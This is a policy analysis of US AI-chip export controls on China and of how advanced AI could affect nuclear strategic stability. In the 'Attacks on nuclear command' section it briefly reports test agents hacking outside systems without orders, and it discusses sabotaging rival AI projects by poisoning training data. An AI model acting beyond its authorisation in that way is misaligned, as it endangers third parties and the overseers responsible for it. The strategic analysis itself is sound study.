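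BIS also says that large rentals to a Chinese main user have been illegal since 2023, and invites companies to report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good defence, or at least a sympathetic one.

The courts may take years to settle this, partly because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency. In the meantime, the threat of future restrictions may be enough to make data centres comply, even if BIS would lose in court. A data centre that loses access to Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

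### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers can buy servers through a front company in a country that needs no licence and ship them on to China, or declare them as something else. A company can also buy chips legally for a data centre abroad and move them later, and an inspector who visits only once won't notice. The licence requirement for five new countries addresses the first purchase, but it can push the trade to another country. BIS can add destinations to the requirement, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

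Estimates of the volume differ. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's data, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, this would be about 1.1 million chips, and more in H100-equivalents if many of them are newer models. The difference could come from smuggling in 2026, or from the definition, because "restricted" chips may include some that Nvidia sold legally before a later rule covered them. The people involved try to hide the volume, so a factor of two between the estimates isn't surprising.

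Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-known case, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of it. ChinaTalk reports that the company bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 MW of capacity in Malaysia. At Western prices for the H100, that money would buy around 200,000 chips, while 68.4 MW would power only about 49,000. The mismatch is a good reason to ask where the other chips are, but it doesn't prove that they went to China. The company could have used other sites, and part of the money may have paid for servers and networking.

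The remaining claims are allegations. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, and that the US government had reportedly wanted to blacklist the company. ChinaTalk reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang a week after the rule came out, under pressure from Trump. No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and an accusation against someone connected with it wouldn't prove that it did.

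The case still matters for judging the new rule, because Megaspeed's customers would have rented through the kind of intermediary that the rule relies on for honest records. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule firmly. Enforcement will also be slow, because BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and its processing times have risen sharply.

### Do the controls slow China down?

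The strongest evidence that Chinese companies lack enough good chips at home is the trouble they take to get foreign ones. They pay smugglers' prices, rent chips in Johor and apply for licences even when their own government wants them to buy Chinese chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s into data centres in Southeast Asia, nearly as many as Chinese companies now rent abroad, and BIS returned the applications without action. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could have obtained only by renting or smuggling.

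Their engineers also complain of a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In late 2025 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to training with less compute. Developers may say such things because they want subsidies or an excuse, but the report's admission is more credible because it appears in a document meant to advertise the model.

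China's compute shortage doesn't by itself show how much the controls contribute to it. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls, since they spend far more on AI. Comparing China before and after the controls can't isolate their effect either, because the first ones came only weeks before the release of ChatGPT set off the present boom, and Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 chips to China for the first year.

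ChinaTalk has tried to calculate how much the new rule alone would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in large clusters. By its estimate, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

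That may be optimistic. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training. If China lost all of it and its remaining compute tripled every year, it would recover the loss in about four and a half months. If the remaining compute doubled every year, recovery would take about seven months. At ChinaTalk's rate, stopping all rentals would set China back more than ten months, so ChinaTalk presumably assumes that Chinese compute will grow more slowly or that rentals will make up a larger share of it by 2028.

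Chinese models trail American models by only months despite a large gap in compute, so delaying China's access to chips by a few more months would probably add less than that to the lag. The delay may have a greater effect on how many people can use Chinese models, because developers can copy a skill through distillation but still need chips to serve a hundred million customers.

The controls have almost certainly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. They have probably also delayed China's best models, by months rather than years, although the evidence for that is much weaker.

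### Do they backfire?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. He wanted to sell more chips, but Nvidia's share did fall. Chinese chipmakers now have about two-fifths of the market, and DeepSeek would probably not be turning to Huawei if it could freely buy Nvidia's chips.

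Even so, Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the policy to 2014, when the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the industry by 2030. The H200 sales provided a rough test, since relaxing American restrictions should have slowed China's shift to domestic chips if the restrictions were its main cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the sales don't appear to have altered China's push for its own AI hardware, and Beijing restricted the imports. This result supports defenders of the controls less than it first appears to, because the controls may have started a change that relaxing them can't reverse.

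Controls on chipmaking machines and memory would limit Huawei's output even if every Chinese developer wanted to switch to Chinese chips. The argument that controls speed up substitution is therefore a stronger objection to the ban on chips than to the ban on machines.

The cost in revenue is easier to see. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025 after Washington blocked sales of the H20. A million H200s at an assumed $30,000 each would bring in $30 billion, of which the US government would take $7.5 billion. But chips have been scarce, and Nvidia loses little by refusing one customer as long as another will buy the same chip. It would lose more if demand elsewhere fell. Much of the cost of the November rule falls on other countries. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and AIAIAI.FYI relays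 a report that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

China has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in some specialised chips, and refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are essential for strong magnets. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, under rules that closely resembled the American ones on foreign-made chips.

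The threat worked, at least for a time. Within weeks Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce, in which China suspended the October measures for a year and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the blacklisted companies' subsidiaries. Tariffs were part of the same dispute, so we can't tell how much of the retaliation the chip controls provoked. But the episode shows that a new control may lead to a shortage of magnets for American car factories, and that Washington will sometimes suspend a control rather than accept one.

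### What would prove each side wrong

Supporters and critics of the controls can both explain almost any event after it has happened. When a strong Chinese model appears, supporters conclude that the controls need tightening, while critics conclude that they don't work. Asking each side what it expects to happen by a certain date is more useful.

If supporters of the controls are right, Chinese companies will have less compute at the end of 2027 than they would have had without them, and their best models will lag further behind. Supporters would be wrong about compute if the rentals in Johor continued under licences, exemptions and new company names. If the rentals clearly fell but the lag stayed at four to eight months and Chinese services kept growing at the same pace, compute would matter less than supporters think. A strong Chinese model in early 2027 would be weak evidence against the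 controls, because a laboratory could have trained it before the February deadline. Nor would a longer lag clearly show that the controls worked, because distillation is also getting harder.

If critics of the controls are right, the controls will produce a Chinese chip industry that can replace Nvidia at home and perhaps compete with it abroad. That prediction would look wrong if Huawei's output in 2028 were near Epoch AI's forecast of about 1 percent of Nvidia's and Chinese laboratories still trained their best models on American chips. The prediction would look much stronger if China began to make high-bandwidth memory in volume, or if data centres in Malaysia that can no longer count on Nvidia started to buy from Huawei.

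### The comparison with Russia

Russia has been under much broader sanctions than China since 2022, covering banks, machinery and most electronics as well as AI chips, yet it makes no advanced chips. Restrictions alone are therefore not enough to create a domestic chip industry, so China's progress owes at least as much to its money, engineers, factories and huge home market as to American pressure.

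Russia is a poor test of how well sanctions work on AI, because it would probably have fallen behind without them. Even before 2022, no Russian company was spending on the scale of Google or Alibaba. Russia's experience does help show why export controls are much better at preventing a country from training frontier models than from building missiles and drones. Russia has kept building these weapons with smuggled Western components, since a missile needs only a handful of ordinary chips and a suitcase can hold hundreds. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of the most expensive chips in one place, and replacements for those that fail.

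The November rule now covers Russian companies too. Freedom Holding is ordering a cluster of up to 2,400 B300 chips in Kazakhstan. Under the rule, supplying the chips would require an American licence if the company rented more than 222 of them to Russian and Chinese customers combined, including Sber.

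## Judging what the spread does to strategic stability

Export controls affect how soon advanced AI reaches China and Russia. Whether its arrival makes nuclear war more likely depends on how it affects the two conditions that make up strategic stability. Crisis stability means no nuclear power expects to do better by striking first in a confrontation. Arms-race stability means none expects to become safer by building more or better weapons.

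A decision can improve one kind of stability and harm the other. If a country moves missiles from fixed silos to submarines, its rivals can no longer hope to destroy them in a surprise attack, so crisis stability improves. But the rivals may respond by building more submarines to hunt the new ones, which would harm arms-race stability.

Both conditions depend heavily on second-strike capability, and the three countries' arsenals differ greatly in size. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon projects China will have 1,000 by the end of the decade. No treaty has limited American and Russian strategic weapons since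 New START expired in February 2026. Because China has the fewest weapons, any technology that helps an attacker find them threatens its second-strike capability the most.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines and lorries so that an attacker can't find them all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says AI might make it possible to pinpoint every mobile launcher and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. Neither capability is publicly known to exist.

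Software can already search satellite images for data centres, but a data centre stays in one place. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, keep track of it until a missile arrives and then hit it. Suppose that an attacker faces 100 launchers and succeeds at each of these steps 90 percent of the time. It would destroy about 73 of them and leave 27. With 99 percent success at each step, about three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 5 percent. (This treats each launcher separately. A weakness that they all share, such as a hacked communications network, would improve the attacker's odds.)

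Even 90 percent seems optimistic, judging by the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks with almost complete control of the sky, and a US Air Force survey later found no firm proof that the aircraft had destroyed any.

Submarines are harder still. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 67 square kilometres after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. At 20 knots, the area exceeds 1,000 square kilometres, so one accurate sighting is not enough. AI can help to pick a faint engine noise out of a recording, but only if the sound reached a sensor.

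Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in 2025 that second-strike forces would survive advances in AI, and the evidence so far favours their view. An attacker would need near-perfect results across a whole arsenal, because the defender needs only a few missiles to get through. Defenders can also use AI, for example to plan unpredictable routes or place decoys.

Their argument is less secure if better detection comes together with better missile defence, because an attacker wouldn't need to find every launcher. If three launchers survived, each with one three-warhead missile, they could send nine warheads, and a defence that stopped 80 percent would let about two through. China and Russia already object to Golden Dome, a proposed American system of global missile defence. In a joint statement of May 2025, described in Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among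 nuclear powers*, they said it undermines the balance between offence and defence. Golden Dome is a long way from stopping 80 percent of warheads, but Beijing has to plan its forces years ahead, so the prospect alone may be a reason to build more missiles.

### Attacks on nuclear command

An attacker could try to stop the order to launch a rival's missiles instead of destroying the missiles themselves. Nuclear command consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and respond. The Chinese and Russian statement also condemned American plans for "left-of-launch" operations, which would neutralise missiles before they leave the ground, for example by hacking.

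AI can already hack ordinary software, but nobody has publicly shown that it can break into a nuclear command system. Those systems are secret, rely partly on isolated networks and have backups. An attacker also can't rehearse against the real system without risking discovery, so it would have to rely on an attack it had never fully tested, and its cities could be destroyed in retaliation if the attack failed.

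Misunderstanding is a more likely danger than a disarming cyberattack. A spy who wants to read messages on a military network needs much the same access as a saboteur who wants to block them. If Chinese officers found foreign code in their early-warning system during a crisis over Taiwan, they would have no quick way of telling whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. They might assume sabotage and prepare to launch. AI increases this risk even if it never defeats a nuclear command system, because it makes intrusions easier and therefore more common.

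An intrusion might not have a government behind it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked outside systems without orders to do so. The Russian military expert Alexander Stepanov raised the episode in a September interview with TASS. If the target were a defence network, Moscow or Beijing might not believe that the agents had acted without orders.

### Faster decisions

A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide how to respond. AI could lengthen that time by checking sensor data faster than a human staff can. It could also shorten it, because if one country's forces react at machine speed, its rivals may feel they have to let software make more of the decisions too.

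Bad warning data has been dangerous before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. A language model trained on examples of real and false alarms might also have classified the report as a false alarm, but there are very few such examples, and none of a real nuclear missile attack.

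There is no public evidence that any of the three states has given an AI model authority over nuclear weapons. The greater risk is that a person keeps formal authority but has no practical basis for disagreeing with the machine. China may become more exposed to this risk. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported in 2024 that the Pentagon expected China to keep much of its arsenal at higher levels of readiness by 2030. Weapons that are ready to fire can be launched before an incoming attack destroys them, but commanders then have little time to find out whether the attack is real.

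### Fear of a permanent lead

This danger concerns AI research itself, while the other three concern particular weapons and systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They suggest that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year.

A small lead could then become a very large one. Suppose one country starts such a process six months before its rival and makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If it could quickly turn the resulting models into weapons, it might gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so complete that it cancels the rival's nuclear deterrent.

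Nearly every step of this remains conjecture. Nobody has run a fully automated research process of this kind, and progress could slow as easy improvements run out or experiments wait for chips. A better model would also have to lead to better weapons, which factories would have to build and soldiers learn to use. And if hidden missiles can survive, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, even a five-year lead in AI wouldn't free a country from the threat of retaliation.

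The fear is well documented. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Stepanov told TASS that American leaders would accept existential risks to humanity as long as Washington controlled military AI. His remark shows that Russian audiences already hear that the United States is seeking AI dominance, though he is only one commentator in state media and his opinion isn't evidence about American capability.

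### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act on this fear. If one country tried to build superintelligence and monopolise its power, its rivals would try to wreck the project before it succeeded. They would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, with an insider or hacker corrupting the training data or degrading the model. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

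In theory, none will make the attempt, because each side knows that the others can do this. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. MAIM is closer to preventive war, because it relies on the threat of attacking something before it is finished to deter states from building it, rather than on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack.

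The theory depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. By the paper's estimate, burying them could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, and compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

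"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers. This is a plausible account of what states could do to one another, but it is premature to treat it as their policy. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that it would attack a rival's AI project, and deterrence requires the rival to know about the threat.

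### Can the threat work?

Critics have questioned whether it would work in practice. They include analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, and the researchers Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis. Their main doubts are about red lines, attribution, dispersed compute and escalation.

A nuclear explosion is an unmistakable red line, but a training run for a dangerous model looks much like a run for a harmless one. Even the start of an intelligence recursion would be hard to see from outside, because developers already use AI for parts of their research and could use it for more each week. A state that attacks early may therefore hit an ordinary commercial service, while waiting for clear evidence may leave it too late to act.

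Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out their escalation ladders and allow inspections, so that they can tell a destabilising project from a consumer product. They also hope that AI inspectors could one day check a project without revealing its secrets. These measures would help, but they depend on rivals cooperating, and most of the inspection technology doesn't yet exist. Maintaining the arrangement they describe would require something very like a treaty, although their theory is supposed to work "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

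Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage for covert sabotage, because an attack can pass for an ordinary failure. But that unpredictability could also lead a developer to blame a rival for an accident. Sabotage that the victim never notices may delay a project, but it can't deter the victim from starting another.

The most useful cyberweapons are the hardest to use for deterrence. If a state openly threatens a rival by revealing a software flaw it plans to exploit, the rival will fix the flaw, whereas a missile still works after the state has paraded it.

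The effect of an attack also depends on how much it would destroy. Colossus 2 holds roughly a tenth of the AI compute in the United States, if the country has five to seven times China's two million H100-equivalents. Losing it would disrupt any run that depended on it, but the developer could move to other sites. A finished model would be even harder to eliminate because its weights are easy to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states could threaten non-AI assets instead. This would get around the problem of dispersed compute, but it would increase the risk of a wider war.

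That risk is the most serious objection. An American missile strike on a data centre in Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and Chinese commanders couldn't be sure that the next missile wasn't meant for their silos. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026 didn't lead to nuclear war, but the two countries had been fighting for years and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such strikes "likely unnecessary" and want states to develop more cyberattacks so that they never need to use missiles. They also propose putting data centres far from cities.

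*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. It also expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.

The threat of sabotage is most believable against a large, visible bid for dominance. So far, private companies have developed frontier AI by improving their products every few months, and the threat is much less believable against them.

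### When a preventive attack seems to pay

A state that considers sabotage has to compare the loss it might prevent with the war it might start. In a very simple model, an attack seems worthwhile if

p × s × L > r × W

Here p is the chance that the rival's lead would be decisive, s is the chance that the sabotage works, L is the loss it would avert, r is the chance that it starts a war, and W is the loss from that war. With illustrative values of 0.5 for s, 100 for L, 0.1 for r and 80 for W, the right side (r × W) equals 8 and the left side (p × s × L) equals 50 × p. The sabotage therefore breaks even when p is 0.16.

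The break-even point varies a great deal with the kind of attack:

| Attack | s | L | r | W | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.16 |
| Covert cyberattack | 0.2 | 100 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.04 |
| Missile strike on data centres | 0.7 | 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.57 |
| Base case, but the rival recovers and most of the loss happens anyway | 0.5 | 25 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.64 |

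A covert cyberattack seems worthwhile even if it will probably fail and the rival's lead is very unlikely to be decisive. Leaders would therefore be most tempted by the kind of attack that is easiest to misread. Their estimate of r may also be too low, because they must guess how a frightened rival would react to discovering the intrusion.

Estimates of a rival's AI matter because they determine p. In the earlier example of a search for a hidden programme, an alarm raised the probability that a large programme existed from 5 to about 30 percent. If such a programme had an even chance of producing a decisive lead, the alarm would raise p from 0.025 to 0.15, just below the base-case threshold. A second, fully independent alarm would raise p to about 0.39, well above the threshold. But if both alarms came from the same faulty source, a state that treated them as independent would be attacking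 because it had counted one mistake twice.

Ordinary errors about AI could have the same effect. An analyst might take "super intelligence" to mean superintelligence, or trust a ranking that counts planned data centres as existing ones. American analysts made a similar error with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

A government that fears sabotage has good reason to make its projects more secret and better protected. This lowers s, which discourages an attack. But secrecy also leaves the rival less certain about what the project can do, and a nervous rival may raise p. Openness has the opposite effects, so neither approach is always safe. Inspections could avoid this trade-off if inspectors were able to confirm what a data centre is doing without learning how to damage it.

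The model leaves out the option of negotiating and any war that might happen without an attack. It also treats a decisive lead as a single event, although a state could gain an advantage in hacking or drones without gaining one in nuclear war. As long as second-strike forces survive, a rival's lead is unlikely to be decisive enough to justify the risk, so p should be low today. Those forces therefore reduce the incentive to attack data centres, as well as deterring attacks on cities.

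### Two states or three

Much deterrence theory assumes two states, and adding Russia complicates it. Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any rival considers it unacceptable. If each of two rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to attack, the chance that at least one will is 19 percent. The victim also has to work out which rival was responsible. Russia could sabotage an American data centre and let suspicion fall on China, which has more to gain from slowing American developers.

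The threat also isn't mutual in Russia's case. The United States and China could each damage the other's frontier AI projects, but Russia has no such project to lose. Washington could deter Moscow only by threatening something else, such as Russia's power grid, which would move the conflict away from AI from the start.

Nuclear planning becomes harder too. Two states can both be satisfied with equal forces, but with three, each might want to match the other two combined, and they can't all succeed. If the United States had as many weapons as Russia and China together, Russia could match the United States and China together only if China had none. American planners could worry about this even without a formal alliance between China and Russia, whose joint statement on Golden Dome shows that they at least coordinate their objections.

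A third state can also make a first strike less attractive. If the United States used much of its arsenal against China, it would have less left to deter Russia. An attacker would have to disarm both rivals or trust that the one it didn't attack would stay out of the war.

### Concentration or spread

Washington might reduce some risks by keeping advanced AI to itself, because fewer governments and companies could then cause an accident or use a model for hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, partly because deterrence works only on people who respond to threats.

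But a more concentrated capability also gives the countries without it more reason to fear a permanent lead. In the base case, an increase in Beijing's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.2 would make an attack seem worthwhile. Chip controls that widen the American lead by a few months probably raise that estimate by much less, though a centralized US project whose declared aim is superintelligence could raise it by much more.

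If capability spreads to several states, each has less chance of gaining a decisive lead. Chinese public models now lag American ones by four to eight months, which is short enough that Beijing can expect to catch up with today's systems and so has little reason to attack them. Some spread among the great powers is therefore probably good for crisis stability. It may be worse for arms-race stability, because close competitors have more reason to hurry.

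The spread of capable hacking models beyond the great powers is harder to welcome. A criminal group that broke into a military network during a crisis could provoke a response meant for a rival government, and open-weight models are already good enough to make such groups more effective. So the spread of AI has probably increased the risk of a nuclear crisis starting by mistake, even though it hasn't made a disarming first strike realistic.

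### What the three governments have agreed

Four sets of talks since 2024 bear on these dangers:

| Date | Leaders | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Documented by both governments |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Documented by both governments |
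| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Claimed by the American side |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no mention of AI | Documented by all three governments |

The 2024 statement was the first in which the United States and China addressed AI and nuclear weapons together. China's official summary echoed the American one, so both leaders were publicly committed to the same principle. But the principle is very narrow, because a person could still base the final decision on a warning produced by software, and neither side can check what the other's software does. Russia wasn't part of the agreement, and Asia Financial noted that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

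The September 2026 summit in Washington added a dialogue and an incident channel, both of which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing didn't confirm that it had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", saying only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording.

Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. It would be most useful after an accident, such as an experimental AI agent breaking into a foreign network, because the responsible government could call before the other side drew its own conclusions. It would be less useful after deliberate sabotage, because the government responsible would deny it.

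The summit did little to slow the competition. Before it began, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi called for regular communication between the two militaries, which could matter more in a crisis over Taiwan than a channel just for AI.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious aims for the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could help both governments recognise a dangerous model, but they would also reveal something about what each country can measure, so each side will probably hold back its best tests. It is unclear whether the dialogue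 held a separate session in November, as the White House had promised, or whether the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen replaced it.

After that meeting, on 19 November, the two governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

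The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is more general. As relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's proposal and mentions neither military decisions nor any agreement by Trump. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September.

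The two accounts are compatible, since Chinese summaries often leave out details and Xi could have agreed to everything Bessent described. But until Beijing confirms the military commitment or the two governments publish a joint text, the only evidence for it is one American official's account. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

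Bessent's version would also permit a lot even if both sides accepted it. He didn't define a "major" military action, and a human can be "involved" by approving a list of targets without having time to read it. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets might comply if an officer launched it. The 2024 statement covers far fewer decisions, but it covers the most important one, and both governments published it.

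On the same day, Trump and Xi held their first three-way summit with Putin. The leaders released a declaration with four short points, which Global Times' *Full text* (2026) reproduces. The fourth reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The others concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The declaration doesn't mention AI.

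The words on nuclear war are much older than the summit. Ronald Reagan used them in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted them in Geneva the next year. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated them in a statement that TASS published in full. That statement went further than the Shenzhen declaration, because the five countries also said that their weapons weren't aimed at one another and that they would strengthen measures against unauthorised or unintended use. The Shenzhen declaration doesn't include a promise of that kind, which would be the natural place for a rule on AI in nuclear command.

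The declaration sets no date for the nuclear dialogue, and the leaders announced no arms-control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Its main value is that China, which has long refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals, has now accepted a three-way conversation about nuclear risks. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises among the three powers, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

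The term "strategic stability" can mislead. The declaration seems to use it in its usual nuclear sense, but Trump and Xi have also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). There it means good relations in general, including on trade and Taiwan. The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for this relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). The plan could succeed on tariffs without making either country's nuclear forces safer.

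Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where new technologies are on the agenda. *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (Mediafax, 2026) reports that Trump doesn't expect Putin to attend, although Russia will send a senior official. A second three-way summit there is therefore unlikely. Trump and Xi could still publish a joint text of what Bessent says they agreed in Shenzhen, and Russia could add its name to the 2024 principle without a summit.
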